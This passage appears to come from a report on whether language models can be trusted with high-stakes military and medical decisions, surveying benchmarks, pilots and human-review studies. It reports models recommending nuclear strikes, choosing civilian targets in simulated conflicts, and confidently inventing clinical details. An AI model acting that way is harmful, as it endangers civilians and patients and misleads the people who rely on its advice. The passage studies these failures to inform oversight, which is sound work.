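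If an explicit objective increased nuclear use in every model, the objective would be a cause. If two models behaved differently under identical conditions, the choice of model would matter too. The design would also show whether factors interact, such as when an objective leads to nuclear use only if time is short. It would need several crises and several wordings of each prompt to ensure that the result didn't depend on one scenario or phrasing.

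People should also play some of the same versions. If the rules lead human experts to use nuclear weapons too, the models' use of them is weak evidence about machines in particular. To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, researchers could keep the payoffs but replace the nuclear crisis with another conflict, such as a price war between two companies. If models escalated only in the nuclear version, the way people write about nuclear strategy would be a likely reason.

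Finding that the objective causes escalation would not be very reassuring, however, because an official who consults a model in a crisis will probably state the government's objectives, including ordinary ones like "Resolve the dispute on our terms."

### Different answers to the same question

An adviser should not change its advice for no reason. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts that Jensen and colleagues used, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give five matching answers about as often. More worryingly, the five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option in 24 per cent of cases.

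The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was to be expected. They also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much. Consistency also doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

The models' answers depended more on which country they advised than on added sentences about the danger. Averaged over the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Adding both a sentence about a threat to the state's survival and one that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4.2 for GPT-5.2, but had no significant effect on most of the others.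 The difference between countries isn't necessarily an error, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. When the prompt was in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, recommendations to launch fell from 93 to 37 per cent. When reasoning in Japanese, models raised the "moral cost" and "millions of lives", which the prompt did not mention. The situation was the same in both languages, so at least one of the two patterns of advice must be wrong under any fixed set of values, unless the choice is a toss-up.

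This language effect fits the definition of brittleness better than anything in the war games. But it looks more like an unstable goal than a faulty world model, since the models could presumably infer in either language that a nuclear strike kills people. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, but their consistency isn't reassuring because they recommended a launch in nearly every condition.

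### Targets and operations in 2026

The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians, so a model's choice of targets can be judged by a clearer standard than its choice of how far to escalate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that, in simulated conflicts, every model tested chose some civilian targets. One model averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and another averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier could affect how often it receives unlawful suggestions. These rates may not apply to models released after 2025 or to real systems, which would add their own data, instructions and reviewers.

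Armed forces are already using language models in practice. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, as part of a larger set of AI systems. AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes that NATO announced in August that its Maven Smart System, which supports commanders' awareness and decisions, had reached full operational capability.

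The figure of 1,000 targets measures speed. It doesn't show how many targets the planners had identified correctly, or how much of the work a language model did. A strike on the wrong building wouldn't by itself prove that a model had made a mistake, because the cause might be an outdated database, a faulty sensor, a wrong coordinate or a person who ignored a warning. To find the cause, somebody would have to reconstruct what each part of the system had represented and recommended, as with Max at the barrier.

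Pressure on these systems may grow as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks, forces have worked through their prepared list and start demanding new targets. Planners can study a prepared target for months, but a new one may have appeared that morning. A system's good performance in the first days would therefore not reliably predict its performance in the third week. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

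### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over military AI in 2026 was mainly about which uses should be allowed. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and restricted the use of its technology in military contracts. Fudan University, citing Reuters, attributes this to a disagreement over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, particularly for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, held that the Pentagon should have access to AI systems for "any lawful purpose", according to the blog post *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026).

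Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March, alleging violations of due process and administrative law, and retaliation for its views. According to the same post, a judge in San Francisco blocked enforcement of the ban on Claude, but an appeals court in Washington left the supply-chain designation in force as the case continued.

Neither position settles whether the model is reliable enough. A lawful use can still be a bad idea if the system fails too often, and a model that is too unreliable to fire a weapon may also be too unreliable to choose the target for a person who fires it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice and says the dispute draws attention away from accuracy. She argues that generative AI is unsuited to the novel situations of war because it is unlikely to solve tasks outside its training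 data.

Khlaaf's premise is out of date as a general statement about the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of dozens of unfamiliar games with few wasted moves. But her conclusion about war could still be right, because those games gave accurate feedback on every action and nobody in them was trying to deceive the player.

### Supervised use or prohibition

Some researchers want to keep language models away from weapons. Cummings (2025), in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a ban until engineers can model and predict hallucinations, the false statements that the models make confidently. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents based on language models are incompatible with proper human control in lethal settings. Commanders want agents that take initiative and interpret goals for themselves, and each of these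 abilities removes a judgement that a person would otherwise make.

At the other extreme, an essay in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels because war is becoming too fast and complex. It acknowledges that people often won't understand the AI's most decisive recommendations. This is a serious drawback, because staff officers can't tell a brilliant plan they don't understand from a bad one until they have tried it.

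CSET takes a position in between. It treats decision support as useful if its scope is narrow and commanders know its limits. Its conditions are fairly concrete:

- Commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances a unit may use the system, and adjust this as conditions change.
- Operators receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations have to pass an examination.
- Units renew their certification regularly and share performance data with the people who test the system.
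- A designated officer records the system's flaws and its users' mistakes, as the services already do for accidents.

CSET's *Coalition Operations* describes the main obstacles to using such systems in alliances as political or bureaucratic. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* makes similar recommendations but puts more weight on purchasing. It recommends that systems meet standards for reliability and ease of human monitoring before the military buys them, and that research be done to make them more reliable.

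The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* contrasts language models with classifiers that identify enemy vehicles. An operator can in principle check whether the object was a tank, count the errors and retrain the classifier. Campaign plans usually can't be scored this way, because nobody carries out the rejected plans. Certification can show that a unit follows its procedures, but not that the plans are good. CSET's conditions therefore support using language models for summaries and narrow, checkable tasks more than for strategic advice.

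People tend to trust machines too readily, but supervision also takes time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer could do little more than read the label, while 50 teams working around the clock would have 72 minutes for each target. Planners may also have checked many of the targets long before the first strike. Whether a human "in the loop" is a real safeguard depends on the number of reviewers, any earlier checks, and whether the reviewers have information about the target that didn't come from the system.

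## Medical decisions

Doctors also have to act on incomplete information, but hospitals treat the same conditions thousands of times and record what happened to each patient. Researchers can therefore compare a model's diagnosis with the recorded one, which is rarely possible for advice about a war.

Current models score close to the maximum on ordinary medical examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models of 2025 each scored above 95 per cent on Japan's national medical examination. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions or answer keys. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models were marked wrong on 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. The models may share a mistake, or the answer key may be wrong. A physician who reviewed samples of popular test questions for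 *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that some were unanswerable because they referred to a missing photograph.

An exam question supplies the important facts and usually a list of possible answers. In a clinic, a patient says that her stomach hurts, and a clinician has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and in what sequence, and when to stop testing and treat her.

### When to stop looking

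Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability p that the patient has appendicitis. In invented units, an unnecessary operation does 1 unit of harm and a missed appendicitis does 4. A scan that is always right costs 0.1 in delay and radiation. Without the scan, operating has an expected harm of 1 − p, and sending the patient home has an expected harm of 4p. The scan is therefore worth ordering if:

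> min(4p, 1 − p) > 0.1

This holds when p is between 2.5 and 90 per cent. Below that range the doctor should send the patient home, and above it she should operate at once.

An overconfident doctor can apply this rule correctly and still do harm. If the evidence supports a 70 per cent probability of appendicitis but she believes it is 95 per cent, she will operate without a scan, with an expected harm of 0.3 instead of 0.1. A multiple-choice question would not reveal her mistake, because appendicitis is the best answer at either probability.

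### Real hospital cases

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested this kind of decision using the records of 2,400 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Every patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel. The model received the history of the patient's illness and could request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis. In another version, it received all the information at once:

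| Model | Received all the facts | Had to request them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The models scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower when they had to gather the facts themselves, but they were far behind doctors even when given all the facts. On 80 cases with all the facts supplied, doctors still in training averaged 87.5 per cent and a more senior doctor scored 92.5 per cent. The doctors didn't take the version in which they had to request information, so how much lower they would have scored on it is unknown.

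The models were also brittle. The researchers presented the examination, laboratory results and scans in all six possible orders, which changes nothing about the patient. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18 points between orders, and the widest ranges for the other two models were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The best order depended on the disease, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before choosing an order.

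These models were weak even by the standards of 2024. Llama 2 Chat correctly identified only 26.5 per cent of abnormally low laboratory results, although the prompt included the normal range. The team could not test GPT-4 because the database's rules forbade sending patient records to outside companies.

Newer models do much better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a larger benchmark from the same database, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. It is also harder, because a model must name the specific test or finding it wants, whereas a request in the older version could return a whole block of notes. The larger models scored 82 to 88 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the very small Qwen3.5 2B. The scores are not directly comparable with Hager's because the cases differ, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

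In a single run, the system in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) misdiagnosed 111 of 599 cases (18.5 per cent) with the original four conditions. In about three quarters of these errors, it named an abdominal disease outside those four, so a test that listed only the four as options would have hidden most of the mistakes. The study also ran each case five times and used agreement between the runs to decide which cases could skip human review. This kept accuracy on the accepted cases more safely above a 95 per cent target than signals from a single run did.

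### Stopping too early

Rarer diseases are still difficult for language models. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment, and the models could request one piece of information at a time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 per cent overall, and the average was 56.3 per cent.

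The models obtained about 57 per cent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 per cent in the last, when several requested just one or two items before answering. They often did not read genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Yet when the researchers graded the written reasoning of 17 models, 91 per cent of the samples passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. A doctor who read only the explanation could easily miss that the model had never requested the decisive test.

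Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that poor searching caused the errors, since a stronger model may be better at both searching and interpreting results. Giving the models the results they had failed to request would separate the effects of searching and interpretation, as Hager's two versions did.

Braitsch and colleagues also report that early mistakes tended to persist. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 per cent were still not fully right at the end. But 51 per cent of initially correct diagnoses also got worse, mostly because the last round required an exact subtype. Naming the general type of leukaemia could earn full marks at first and only part marks later, so some of the apparent persistence of errors reflects a harder final question. The strongest models also recovered well,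 with Opus 4.6 correcting seven of its eight early errors.

Models show a similar gap between examinations and practice when they work in electronic health records. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 46.3 per cent of tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than a third on all three attempts. The next-best model, Opus 4.6, completed 31.7 per cent on a single attempt. Later models still make mistakes when evidence is missing. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) includes questions that can't be answered from the evidence in the patient's record. On those questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.67 and some cheaper models scored below 0.4. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on questions whose answer was yes.

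### Altered questions and unusual patients

Changing an exam question can show whether a model depends on familiar patterns. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a standard test and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer to 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions. Accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6 to 79.4 for o3-mini, and from 80.9 to 42.6 for Llama 3.3.

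The alteration makes the questions harder as well as less familiar, because one has to be confident that every treatment listed is wrong to answer "none", but only has to compare them to pick the best. Doctors might also lose a few points on the altered questions, but the researchers didn't test any. The added difficulty could explain much of DeepSeek-R1's drop, but it seems unlikely to explain all of Llama's. In a related test of 17 models, *CLEAR* (2026) also found that models were worse at choosing "None of the above" when the right answer was missing than at choosing the right answer when it was there. The late-2026 models still need to be tested on Bedi's questions.

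A model can also fail by not changing its answer when it should. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a patient's age or sex, the severity of a symptom, or whether a symptom was present. On average, the open models mentioned the new detail and changed their answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases. Not every edit should change the diagnosis, so the ideal figure is well below 100 per cent. A model that overlooks the word "no" before "chest pain" will still appear stable in a test that rewards only consistency.

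*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 questions about atypical patients, written to exploit the Einstellung effect, in which a habitual solution blocks a better one. In one question, a patient born without a brain takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain. In another, an amputation rules out the usual way of rechecking a blood pressure reading. OpenAI's o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff, which doesn't exist. About half of the questions included an option to seek more information.

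Five physicians averaged 66 per cent on these questions. The best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent and o1 scored 48, and the models were overconfident. By January 2026, the best reasoning models had reached the physicians' level, and the top five models correctly answered 55 to 70 per cent of the questions that physicians most often missed. The questions were public by then, so some models may have been trained on them. Weaker models still score poorly, and the average across the 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested was 36.8 per cent.

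Stronger models may also fail in less obvious ways. In *MedEinst* (2026), which used cases built around similar traps, some models never mentioned the decisive evidence. GPT-5 tended to mention it but invent a mechanism that made it fit the wrong diagnosis. A supervising doctor would probably catch an omission more easily than a plausible but false explanation.

### Members of the public

All of these tests give the model information in a doctor's words. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when members of the public supply the information. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally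 would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

The models did well when they received the full description and answered alone, but much of this was lost when people used them:

| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Answer of a model working alone | 94.9% |
| Anywhere in a participant's conversation with a model | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

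The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that the chatbot users had. Chatbot users were right about what to do less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss came from missing facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user added more later. Another part came from how the models presented their suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were right, and users had trouble telling which. Only 38.7 per cent of the conditions in the users' final answers were right.

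Users were not responsible for all of these errors. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and a good doctor asks about what is missing. A model that gives advice based on an incomplete account has stopped gathering information too early, just like one that skips the scan. Some of the errors came entirely from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly sent to emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when the models were tested without users and given all the facts, they recommended the right action only 56.3 per cent of the time.

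The models mostly had the medical knowledge, and the study attributes much of the failure to the exchange between person and model. Examination scores and trials with simulated patients both predicted this failure poorly. The simulated patients, played by a language model, got better results than the real participants. The study used chatbots from 2024, and its participants were only imagining an illness. A newer model might ask better questions, but confirming that would require another trial with people.

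### Assistants in real clinics

A trained clinician can gather the facts and leave the model to look for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult this way. The tool checks the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong, but the clinician makes the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

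This is strong evidence of a kind that the laboratory tests can't provide. The patients were real, nobody had selected their illnesses to suit the model, and current systems have since surpassed that model. Penda's earlier software followed decision trees written by people and struggled with the variety of situations in the clinics, so explicit rules were more brittle than the model in this setting. The main limitation is that patients did not necessarily recover faster or more often just because reviewers found fewer errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also took part in the study.

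How a tool fits into the work seems to matter as much as the model. In a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that did better on its own, much as Bean's participants often failed to use a correct suggestion. Penda had worked on when its tool should interrupt, to avoid tiring clinicians with alerts, and had actively encouraged them to use it.

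An April 2026 study in *Science* went beyond tidy written cases and compared a language model with physicians on tasks that included emergency-room triage from real, messy patient data. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, the model outperformed the physicians across a wide range of tasks. The researchers called for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time of the decision. Such trials are needed because a comparison on existing records can't show what would have happened if staff had acted on the model's advice.

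### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah now lets an AI system make a few treatment decisions itself. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which its system assesses patients with acne and prescribes a treatment without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of supervision:

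| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for twelve months and allows only the services in Nolla's proposal. It forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's output, and it states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

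The design limits novelty mainly by limiting what the system can do. Even in a strange case, it can't prescribe a powerful pill or start treatment for another disease, so most mistakes should cause irritation or delay rather than serious injury. Acne is also common, so the first few hundred patients should include most of the ordinary variation, and a frequent error should appear while a physician is still checking every case.

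A short list of creams does not restrict which patients use the system. A patient may have a different skin disease that resembles acne, or acne caused by a hormonal disorder or a medicine. The right decision may then be to prescribe nothing and refer the patient, and having fewer creams to choose from doesn't make that decision easier. A patient may also fail to mention a pregnancy, which rules out some acne creams. A reviewing physician who sees only what the patient told the system will miss it too. Bean's transcripts suggest that patients will often leave out such facts unless the system asks about them directly.

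The early stages may also miss rare errors. If physicians found nothing wrong with the first 500 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. Checking a weekly sample can help catch errors that appear when the patients or the software change later, but only if the sample is large enough. A fault affecting one patient in 200 would appear in a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions only about one week in ten.

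Another Utah pilot sets explicit standards for relaxing supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, a company whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98 per cent agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Agreement is a useful but imperfect measure, because a busy physician may accept what the system proposes without checking it.

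Renewals also raise a different problem from new prescriptions, because the patient may have changed since the medicine was first prescribed. A system that has the right rules for a drug can still renew it wrongly if its record of the patient is a year old. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic, warning that patients who get refills without an assessment could stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

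## What would justify relying on a model for a high-stakes decision

Utah will relax its supervision of Legion's prescription renewals if the system agrees with physicians often enough over a set number of requests. Many proposals for trusting a model depend on a test record like this, but simple arithmetic limits how much it can show.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95 per cent confidence level, set this chance to 5 per cent:

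> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that completes 300 trials without a failure probably has a failure rate below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. A system that only just meets that standard will usually not pass, because with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure.

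The trials also have to be independent. A developer who runs 3,000 cases ten times each has 30,000 results, but if the system always answers the same case the same way, those results count as only 3,000 trials and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

The bound lapses when conditions change. Ruth could make 30,000 deliveries without a mistake before the roadworks, and the taxi network trained on shortest routes navigated almost perfectly until researchers added detours. Even a few novel cases can outweigh all the familiar ones. If a system fails once in 10,000 familiar cases but in half of novel ones, and 1 per cent of cases are novel, its overall failure rate is:

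> 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051

That is about 51 times the tested rate. The bound also stops applying if the model is replaced with a new version, because the trials tested the old one.

Rare disasters may not appear in the test. If a dangerous combination of circumstances arises once in 100,000 cases, there is a 74 per cent chance that it never occurs in 30,000 trials. A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the plausible rate of disasters, but a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would fall within that limit and would mean nearly one disaster a day in a service that makes 10,000 decisions a day. The rule of three also doesn't account for severity, so a skin cream that causes irritation and a death each count as one failure.

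### A good record or a sound world model

Despite these limits, a sound world model shouldn't be a precondition for trusting a system with important decisions. People rely on many things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Hospitals judge surgeons by their training, examinations and results, not by how their brains work. A sound world model isn't sufficient either, since the taxi network trained on random walks had an accurate map and still made illegal turns. Nobody can yet verify the whole world model of a large language model, so requiring a sound one would rule out even uses in which the record is excellent.

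A good track record is not enough to justify relying on a model, because it may not hold outside the tested setting. In the late 1950s, thalidomide had a reassuring record as a sedative for adults, but it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Engineers could have found that fault before launch by comparing the program's limits with the planned trajectory, but they cannot check a language model this way because its weights contain no such readable limits.

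*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows theoretically that an AI's past behaviour narrows down what it will do in a new environment but generally doesn't determine it, because different world models can fit the same behaviour and lead to different actions later. Stronger models may at least be easier to predict, although a consistent belief can still be wrong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that an observer who infers a single underlying belief from some of a model's answers can predict others, and that this works much better for more capable models.

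The two positions fit different circumstances. A good record is enough where somebody can keep conditions stable, collect enough cases and tolerate the failures that the bound allows. Elsewhere, users need a reason to expect good performance to carry over to new cases, and a sound world model would be one. Without a sound world model, they can try to use the model only under tested conditions or check its proposals by other means.

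### Limits, abstention and outside checks

An operating range specifies which tasks, users and conditions a system is for. Its main benefit is to keep the test record relevant. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports good results from a narrow-range system that helps pathologists read lung samples. Of 5,264 readings made with its help, 9.1 per cent changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 0.6 per cent became less accurate.

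A range is of little use if nobody enforces it. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Anthropic also learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan a January 2026 raid into Venezuela.

Software can help by detecting unfamiliar input, but how unfamiliar an input looks is an unreliable guide to whether the difference matters. A detector that compares photographs of Max's town might raise an alarm about the repainted bakery and miss a closure that is out of view. Strict limits also reduce how often a system is useful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, an assistant that searches the medical literature and checks whether it has found enough evidence to answer. It met that standard on only 45.5 per cent of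 4,855 dermatology questions.

A model can also abstain when it is unsure, provided its confidence is calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. An overconfident model will act alone when it should defer to a person, much as an overconfident doctor operates for appendicitis without a scan.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its own success, though most could predict it better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling their successes from their failures, although Claude models did improve. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.

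Good confidence estimates can greatly reduce the number of cases people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability target, one system needed human review for 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other for 29.6 per cent.

Abstaining can itself mislead people, however. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The researchers compared decisions made without AI, with mostly wrong AI predictions, and with a message that the AI was leaving that decision to the clinician:

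| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI, but they missed needed ones about as often as when they saw wrong predictions. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The experiment also made abstention easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a real system would have to guess.

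Outside checks test the proposal itself instead of relying on the model's assessment of it. A solver can check whether a plan meets written constraints, a simulator can estimate the plan's effects, and explicit rules can block a dose above a safe limit. The checker needs a world model too, but often a much smaller one. A program that rejects routes through closed streets needs only an up-to-date list of closures. It will approve a bad route if the list is out of date, just as a dosage rule will approve a dangerous dose if the patient's recorded weight is wrong. A simulator written by a language model also needs checking, since only about one in five of the game programs in the November study exactly matched the true rules.

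Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach while evidence accumulates, as in Utah's acne pilot. The rule of three can help set the size of each stage. After 300 clean cases the failure rate could still be 1 per cent, so a next stage of 3,000 cases could contain 30 failures. If that is too many, the next stage should be smaller, or reviewers should keep checking every case. Staged release doesn't work for decisions that arise once in ten years, or for harm that takes ten years to appear.

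### How well people catch mistakes

The last safeguard is usually a person who approves what the model proposes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. They may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

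Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of human review in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. The researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

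Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify fewer requests for approval. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But real users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That is reasonable because most of the requests are harmless, but it also gets people into the habit of clicking yes.

Wrong advice affects even doctors, who have more reason to be careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is a high error rate for a working product.

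Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered correct advice from GPT-4o scored 84.9 per cent on average. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent, although they were free to ignore the advice.

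A reviewer who checks a model's sources conscientiously can still be misled, because sources that seem to support a wrong answer can make it more persuasive. In Chanda's study, CORA raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the citations themselves, harder questions may explain part of the difference.

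The best evidence for human reviewers comes from the military. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

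Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the answers were also easy to check. In the rounds analysed, anyone could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. A physician reviewing a diagnosis rarely has such a quick, independent way to check it.

People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Aversion can still be deadly. By their account, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

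Information about a model's reliability can help people review its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

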